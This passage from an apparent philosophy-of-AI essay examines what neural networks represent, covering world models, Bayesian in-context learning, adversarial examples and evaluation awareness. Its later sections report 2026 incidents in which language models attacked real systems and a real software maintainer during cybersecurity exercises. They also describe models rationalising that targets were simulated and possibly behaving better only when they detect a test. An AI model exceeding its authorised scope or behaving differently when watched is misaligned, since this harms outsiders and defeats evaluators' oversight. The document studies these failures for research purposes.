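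Fine-tuning may also fail to bring out something the network has. The researchers also ran their first test on networks trained on Othello, and concluded that these networks extrapolate from which moves are legal more than from the board itself. Yet when they fine-tuned a transformer to predict which colour had more discs, earlier training on Othello raised its accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent. That is hard to explain unless the earlier training had given it a good deal of information about the board. The first test measures which rules a network picks up easily, and a network can score low on it even when useful states are present.

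*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn from the data which symbols stood for neighbouring places. A linear probe of the symbols' internal codes recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a network without accurate positions can't compute accurate distances or forces. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training to make the networks robust to small errors.

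They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With only two, a good prediction has to be close to

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity accounts for the rest. Linear probes recovered the force from these networks with an R² of about 0.999. In networks that could use 100 past positions, the R² for force was about 0.9, but probes recovered the length and width of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The networks with the longer memory also predicted better.

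All these networks were trained on orbits that obey Newton's law, so the law is a condition of their success. What they contain depends on how much memory the designer gave them. In the long-memory networks, some state seems to carry the dimensions of the particular ellipse, while the claim that all orbits are ellipses is at most built into how the network uses those dimensions. The short-memory networks have a state that correlates with the force. This falls short of Newton's law, because the sun had the same mass in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues probed the networks but did not intervene on these states, so they have not shown that either kind of network uses them.

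Even a stored statement of the law might not help. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and the force on it at 10 of 450 moments. They asked for the remaining values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text contained plenty of physics. As with Cummins's novice and expert system, having a claim available as a premise is different from having a procedure that fits it.

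### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Many researchers think this in-context learning works by Bayesian inference. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) summarises Xie and colleagues' influential 2022 version of this idea. On this account, the training text comes from a mixture of hidden sources, and the model infers from the prompt which source it is dealing with. The prior would reflect how common each source was in training.

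A coin of unknown bias is the simplest case. If every bias is equally likely at first, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip after *h* heads in *n* flips is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the first flip lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is therefore 2/3, whereas a rule that used the observed frequency would assign it a probability of 1.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) test the *martingale property*, a consequence of the Bayesian account. For example, a company with results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial might ask a language model to invent the other 50 results, one after another. The invented results add no new information, so on average they should not change the model's predictions.

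The coin rule passes this test. After one head, it invents another head with probability 2/3 and then predicts heads with probability 3/4. It invents a tail with probability 1/3 and then predicts heads with probability 1/2. The average is

(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

which is where it started. If a model instead moved to 0.9 after inventing a head and 0.5 after a tail, the average would be about 0.77, and the model would have become more confident on the strength of its own inventions.

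Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the results of 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Most models passed the tests for Bayesian behavior over 25 further flips, though GPT-4 often failed, and failures were more common over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and diseases written in ordinary language. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, though their tasks were small and artificial. They suggest that GPT-4 may have done worse than older models because of the later training that makes models follow instructions.

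Passing would not have proved the opposite. A rule that starts at 1/2 and moves halfway towards each new result, so that a head takes it to 3/4, would also pass, because inventing flips leaves its average prediction unchanged. But its prediction depends on the order of the flips. A head followed by a tail takes it to 3/8, while a tail followed by a head takes it to 5/8. For a coin, the order shouldn't matter, and on the Bayesian rule it doesn't.

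Real language models have the same fault, since their predictions often change with the order of the examples in a prompt. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) counts this as a clear violation of what the Bayesian reading requires. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply that researchers should measure how much the order effects reduce accuracy instead of treating them as a refutation. They found that models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a rule that copies observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples. They traced the order effects to the transformer's positional encodings, which represent each word's place in the text.

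On the Bayesian reading, the models assume that the examples come in no particular order. A designer could build that assumption in, much as weight sharing builds in indifference to position, but standard transformers have no such constraint, and their behavior fits the assumption only approximately. For these models, the assumption is at best a rough description that the theorist adds.

The case is better for networks that researchers train to do Bayesian inference. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce whole posterior distributions from data in the prompt, with results about as good as those of standard statistical methods. But as with the estimates of speed, good results don't show whether a network represents its prior. A system can follow the coin rule by counting heads and flips, then adding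 1 to the first count and 2 to the second. The counts represent the evidence so far. The added numbers suit a world in which all biases are equally common, but no state of the system has to represent that world, so the prior could be wholly built in.

### Experiments that brains seldom allow

Hershberger had to rear chickens in cages lit from below to find out whether they learn that light comes from above. A researcher can look up what a network trained on, or train another that differs in only one respect. Liu and colleagues varied the length of memory in this way, and Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with different codes for position. *Learning Source Structure* goes further and specifies the complete prior behind the training data, so that it can compare a transformer's errors with those of the ideal Bayesian predictor for that prior.

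These advantages are smaller with commercial models. Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune the three language models they tested, because their owners keep the weights private. Even a full training history shows only where an assumption came from, not whether the network stores it or merely has weights that work well when it is true.

Researchers can also replace one internal estimate with the true value and leave everything else unchanged, as Noor and Arifin did with Depth Pro's focal length. Nobody can do this with a person's estimate of their own speed. Psychologists can only change the evidence for it, which may affect other estimates as well.

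Researchers can change the environment just as freely. Shepard couldn't raise an animal outside three-dimensional space, but a programmer can easily simulate a universe with a different law of gravity. Even a plain object can reveal what a network has learned. *Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) describes a network meant to calculate depth from a pattern of stripes projected onto objects. The stripes indicate depth even on a flat surface. But when the researchers showed the network a bare flat surface 1.8 metres away, well within its training range, it gave most of the surface a depth near zero, as it did for empty background. It had apparently learned that where there is no shape there is no object, an assumption that held in training.

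Retraining a network in a changed environment can remove one such assumption and introduce another. Noor and Arifin trained a depth model on zoomed photographs so that its estimates would agree at every zoom. Enlarging a crop also blurs it, so the model first learned to treat blurred pictures as zoomed ones. α fell close to zero for the right reason only after they added a penalty for responding to blur. It was then 0.05 on street scenes and 0.07 on indoor ones, but the model lost some accuracy on other photographs.

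## When does saying what a network represents explain what it does?

People can see what has gone wrong when a depth model treats zooming in as moving closer, but some of the mistakes image classifiers make look inexplicable. An *adversarial example*, for instance, is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Facchin argues that such errors count against Egan because the function a classifier computes and the facts about its environment can't explain them, and the explanations researchers give mention what the classifier represents.

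### Errors that spread between networks

Facchin starts from Egan's account of ordinary mistakes. If the brain computes too large a difference between the hand and the cup, the hand overshoots, and the larger the excess, the worse the overshoot. Facchin infers that mathematical contents explain a pattern of errors only if they vary systematically with it. Adversarial errors form a pattern, since an image altered to fool one classifier often leads others to the same wrong answer. But those classifiers may have different numbers of layers and entirely different weights, so their mathematical contents differ. Facchin concludes that these contents can't explain the shared errors. He adds that content isn't a temporary placeholder for an unknown function here, because engineers built the classifier to turn a list of pixel values into a probability for each label.

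But that description fits every image classifier, including one that never makes a mistake. A particular classifier's errors all follow from the function it computes, which depends on its weights. People often create adversarial examples by calculating from the weights which small changes to an image will affect the output most.

As an example, a toy classifier labels pictures as cats or dogs using two scores. The first, *e*, measures ear shape and is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second, *t*, measures a faint texture in the fur and is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. The classifier computes *e* + 40*t* and outputs "cat" if the total is positive. An ordinary dog gets −1 − 2 = −3. Someone who can alter the pixels only enough to move each score by at most 0.1 can still raise the dog's ear score to −0.9 and its texture score to 0.05. The total becomes −0.9 + 2 = 1.1, so the classifier outputs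 "cat", although the ears still look like a dog's.

The weights explain this error completely, but they don't explain why a second classifier with other weights would make it too. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function *f* from an image to a number. Let *y* be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f* is above zero, and robustly useful if the average stays above zero after the most damaging small change to each image. In the toy example, the average for the texture score is 0.05, but such changes can lower it to −0.05, so the score is useful but not robustly useful. The average for the ears falls only from 1 to 0.9, so they are robustly useful.

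To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered pictures until a classifier gave them wrong labels, attached those wrong labels to the pictures, and trained a new network on them. A person looking at this training set would see mistakes such as dogs labelled as cats, yet the new network did far better than chance on unaltered photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

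This is a fact about photographs, so Egan can include it in the ecological component. Networks that learn from similar photographs will tend to use the same fragile patterns and make the same errors, whatever their weights. Facchin doubts that the environment can explain the shared errors, because they carry over even between networks with different training sets. But in the 2013 experiments he cites, Szegedy and colleagues divided one collection of pictures into two training sets, so both sets would have contained the same patterns.

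Facchin also objects that the definition of a feature is meant to capture the everyday idea of representing visible properties, and that "small" changes are small by human standards. Neither point shows that the classifier represents anything. The texture would correlate with cats even if no network used it. Human standards matter because we are asking why the network disagrees with people.

Later work suggests that not all adversarial errors have the same source. In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network, did not carry over to others, and contained no useful pattern, so the explanation for those errors has to lie in the peculiarities of that network. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) has suggested that some of the fragile patterns may be artefacts, which depend on how networks process images as well as on the images. A lens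 flare also depends on both the sun and the lens, and it can still be a good guide to where the sun is. We can give these explanations in terms of weights, processing and images, without saying what any state represents.

Another explanation that Facchin discusses is harder to restate without mentioning content. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people shown adversarial images could guess, well above chance, which label a machine would choose. They suggest that networks fail to distinguish looking *like* something from looking to *be* it. A plush toy may look like a tiger, but nobody thinks it appears to be one. A deflationist could reply that people can give two answers about the toy, whereas a classifier must use its one output for both. This reply describes the classifier's structure, and we could test it by training a network with two outputs.

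The content of the toy classifier's texture score is as open to dispute as that of the frog's state. Shea's appeal to history would favour the label "cat", and Heemskerk's decoding rule would favour "texture". But anyone who knows the formula can already predict the classifier's answer to every picture, so neither label improves the prediction. Labels are more useful when the function is too complicated for anyone to follow, because they can then serve as hypotheses about how the network will respond to inputs that nobody has tried.

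### "The model believes it is being tested"

Researchers call a large language model *evaluation-aware* if it distinguishes tests from ordinary use or, as people often put it, believes it is being tested. This is one of the most consequential labels they give these models, because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

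The label covers several different things. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether the models would attack outsiders who had no part in the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They read the reasoning each model wrote while it worked, and counted remarks that the surroundings were simulated and remarks that the exercise was a test of the model's conduct. They kept the two counts separate because a model that treats its targets as simulated may attack more than it would in the real world, while one that suspects a test of its conduct may attack less.

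The results also depend on how researchers ask. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be being tested in only 2 per cent of runs. But when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified such a test. Its activations may have carried this information all along, or the question may have led it to work out an answer that had played no part in its behaviour.

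Evidence from inside a model could help answer this question. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in a version of Meta's Llama 3.3. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an intervention in which researchers suppressed internal directions associated with evaluation. The model then behaved worse in some of the safety tests, so those directions evidently helped to restrain it.

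In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes in computer code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use, so they knew what the behaviour depended on. They then steered the model along a direction derived from the version that existed before this training. The steered model wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was being evaluated. Since the direction predates the training, it must relate to evaluation, or to something that usually accompanies evaluation, and not just to type hints.

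One such thing is artificiality. Staged tests often contain invented companies, round sums and unlikely coincidences, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves suggest that existing safety tests look artificial to models. Suppose researchers find a direction that is active for 100 staged tests and inactive for 100 ordinary requests. One team labels it "this is a test", and another labels it "this text looks artificial". Both labels fit all 200 prompts. To choose between them, the teams need prompts for which the labels make different predictions:

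| New prompt | If the label is "this is a test" | If the label is "this text looks artificial" |
|---|---|---|
| A staged test with an invented company | active | active |
| An ordinary request in natural prose | inactive | inactive |
| A genuine request full of placeholder names and round sums | inactive | active |
| A real letter, with a note that the model's reply is part of a test | active | inactive |

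The last prompt has to mention the test, because a test that nothing gives away should look like ordinary use under either label.

Now suppose a bank uses the model to check payments, and the model checks more carefully when the direction is active. If "this is a test" is the right label, developers can rewrite their tests in natural prose, mention that they are tests, and still see the extra care. If "this text looks artificial" is right, the model will stop taking extra care with the rewritten tests, and will take more care with real customers who use placeholder names.

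Whichever label is right, suppressing the direction in the original tests would reduce the extra care, and amplifying the direction in ordinary requests would increase care. So an intervention can show that a direction matters without showing how to label it. In the Othello network, "mine" and "belonging to the player about to move" always pick out the same pieces. The two labels here imply different treatment of the bank's customers, so choosing between them is not just a matter of wording.

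### What the 2026 incidents say about an attributed assumption

A similar attribution became important in 2026, after several language models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic examined four such incidents in a September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In July the company had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September because the explanation had relied "solely on what Claude said it believed".

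The most serious of these incidents involved Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written in its reasoning that the evidence was real for only 1 per cent of its actions. For 72 per cent it had described the evidence as part of the simulation, and for the rest it had not addressed the question. The comparison isn't quite even, because the copies had to give a verdict and the original run did not, but that can't explain why the model described the evidence as simulated for 72 per cent of its actions. The model could recognise signs of the real internet, and something in the earlier context changed how it described them.

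Anthropic then replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, and edited the evidence to make the target look more real. With the edit, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it took the next step towards the plan in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the edit. If the model had judged the plan acceptable because "this is only a simulation", doubt about that premise should have made it less likely to go ahead. The result is strong evidence against the July explanation.

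The model was still somewhat sensitive to the difference. When Anthropic added one line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued on its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The assumption seems to have played a different part in two other incidents. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, but it did so in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. Researchers then wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves. It stopped every time when they began with a statement that its surroundings were real, never when they began with a statement that its surroundings were simulated, and 14 per cent of the time with a neutral opening. The written claim acted rather like a premise in this model. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that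 its target was a real company but took the company to be part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed, so someone who looked only for the assumption "this is simulated" would have missed the more important assumption that the attack was authorised.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) covers a separate case from July 2026, in which Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. AISI was at first more cautious than Anthropic, saying in its August report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

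Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this incident in a simulator. The model resumed its task from a summary of its earlier work, to which they added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. With about four, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it went on with the attack in all 25 replays. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25.

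Correcting the digital thermostat's stored number changes both its display and its heating, but the clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. Either no single state informed both its answers and its actions, or one did but had little effect on the actions. In its own incident, Anthropic found some signs that the model was indifferent to whether its surroundings were real or simulated. The model reasoned five times that its next step would work either way, though none of those steps was itself harmful.

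Perhaps, too, the question of harm often didn't come up until someone asked it. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues studied, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which a model attacked. In some of the other runs, "it assumed that nobody would be hurt" may mean only that the attack would have been harmless if nobody real had been involved. That is a condition of success, and it gives us no reason to look for a state in the model with that content.

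The answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm real people, six of seven models often said yes and attacked anyway. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and actions.

Position may explain why one line stopped the model in Anthropic's replays while 16 clarifications failed in AISI's. Anthropic's line came immediately before the next action, whereas AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary. Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that position matters. A reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came last, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns followed it. An assumption that the model had stored for general use should not lose its effect so quickly.

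Both organisations suspect that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, models treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. This is good evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that the model had reached a different conclusion and kept it out of its written reasoning.

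To check whether a model had concluded that its surroundings were real or simulated, Anthropic used a tool that describes the model's activations in sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's descriptions indicated that they were real. But the activations might represent only that something looks like a genuine web page. A convincing copy might produce the same description even if the model had good reason to think it was a copy.

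The tool also described some of the model's later answers as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that this may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. For the research model, Anthropic checked answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop, and found no reliable sign of rationalisation. But those answers contained no argument for continuing, so this result fits both readings. A better check would be to ask a model to write the same argument as a debating exercise, with no task to continue. If the tool still gave the same description, it would probably be describing the text.

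### Three views and the experiments they recommend

For a deflationist like Egan, the experiments already explain what the model did. They show which changes in the input alter the model's answers, which alter its actions, and how quickly a reminder loses its effect. "The model assumed it was in a simulation" is a gloss on these facts, and a poor one here, because it suggests that the model would have stopped if it had known it was not in one. A deflationist would recommend more experiments of the same kind, such as moving AISI's clarifications to just before the next action, or Anthropic's single line to an earlier summary. These experiments can be run without deciding what the model believed.

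A realist would say that something in Mythos 5 presumably represents whether its surroundings are real, since copies of the model could classify the evidence and its answers changed when the evidence did. But no one has shown that this state guides its actions. The realist would therefore look for the state, test whether another label fits it better, and change it directly without changing the text. If the model's answers changed and its actions did not, the content would explain only the answers. If both changed, the content would explain why the model sometimes stopped, but it would remain unclear why written evidence so rarely changed the state enough. A realist like Shea would also want to know what training had rewarded the state for doing. Neither AISI nor Anthropic could settle that. AISI lacked information about the training, and Anthropic searched its training data without finding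 a single cause of the bias.

Dennett offers a third approach. We can predict what a system will do from its physics or from what its designers built it to do. We can also adopt what he calls the *intentional stance*, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, if this works reliably, the system really has those beliefs, even if it has no separate internal state for each one. In a similar spirit, Facchin notes that a request to open a window may be spoken, emailed or made with a gesture. These requests have little in common physically, but someone who knows what they mean can predict that a window will probably open.

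The stance attributes beliefs and desires together. If Mythos 5 believed its target was simulated and wanted above all not to harm real people, then persuading it that the target was real should have stopped it. It mostly didn't, so a follower of Dennett would try a different combination, such as a strong desire to finish the task and a weak concern about who might be harmed. This fits the actions better. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. When it didn't, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it should attack more often when the obstacles are smaller. Claude Opus 5 tried this in only 1 per cent of runs and mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, so removing obstacles should affect it less.

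A follower of Dennett would also vary what the model stands to gain or lose. Anthropic did this by telling the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. With that assurance, the model always gave up within four turns when run from a point soon after its assigned target had shut down. This suggests that it was trying to follow its instructions and had no strong wish to attack anyone. But Dennett's stance may not yield one definite belief for Mythos 5. If its answers fit one belief and its actions another, and both change with the wording and timing of a reminder, Dennett could accept that there is no further fact about what it "really" believed.

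The three approaches differ most over Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost never tried to deliver harmful code in the same exercises, but they also identified the exercises as tests of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models have improved or only become better at recognising tests. A realist would suppress the state that seems to represent being tested and see whether the attacks return. A follower of Dennett would try to build exercises with no sign of a test and see whether the models still refrain from attacking. A deflationist would remove the signs one at a time and record how the rate of attacks changes.

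Suppose suppressing the state did bring the attacks back, but the state turned out to be just as active for genuine requests that look artificial. The realist would have to withdraw the claim that it represents being tested, while the deflationist would simply change the gloss. A follower of Dennett would ask how the models respond to those genuine requests. If they treated them in every way as tests, he could say that the models mistakenly believe they are being tested, even though no state inside them has exactly that content.
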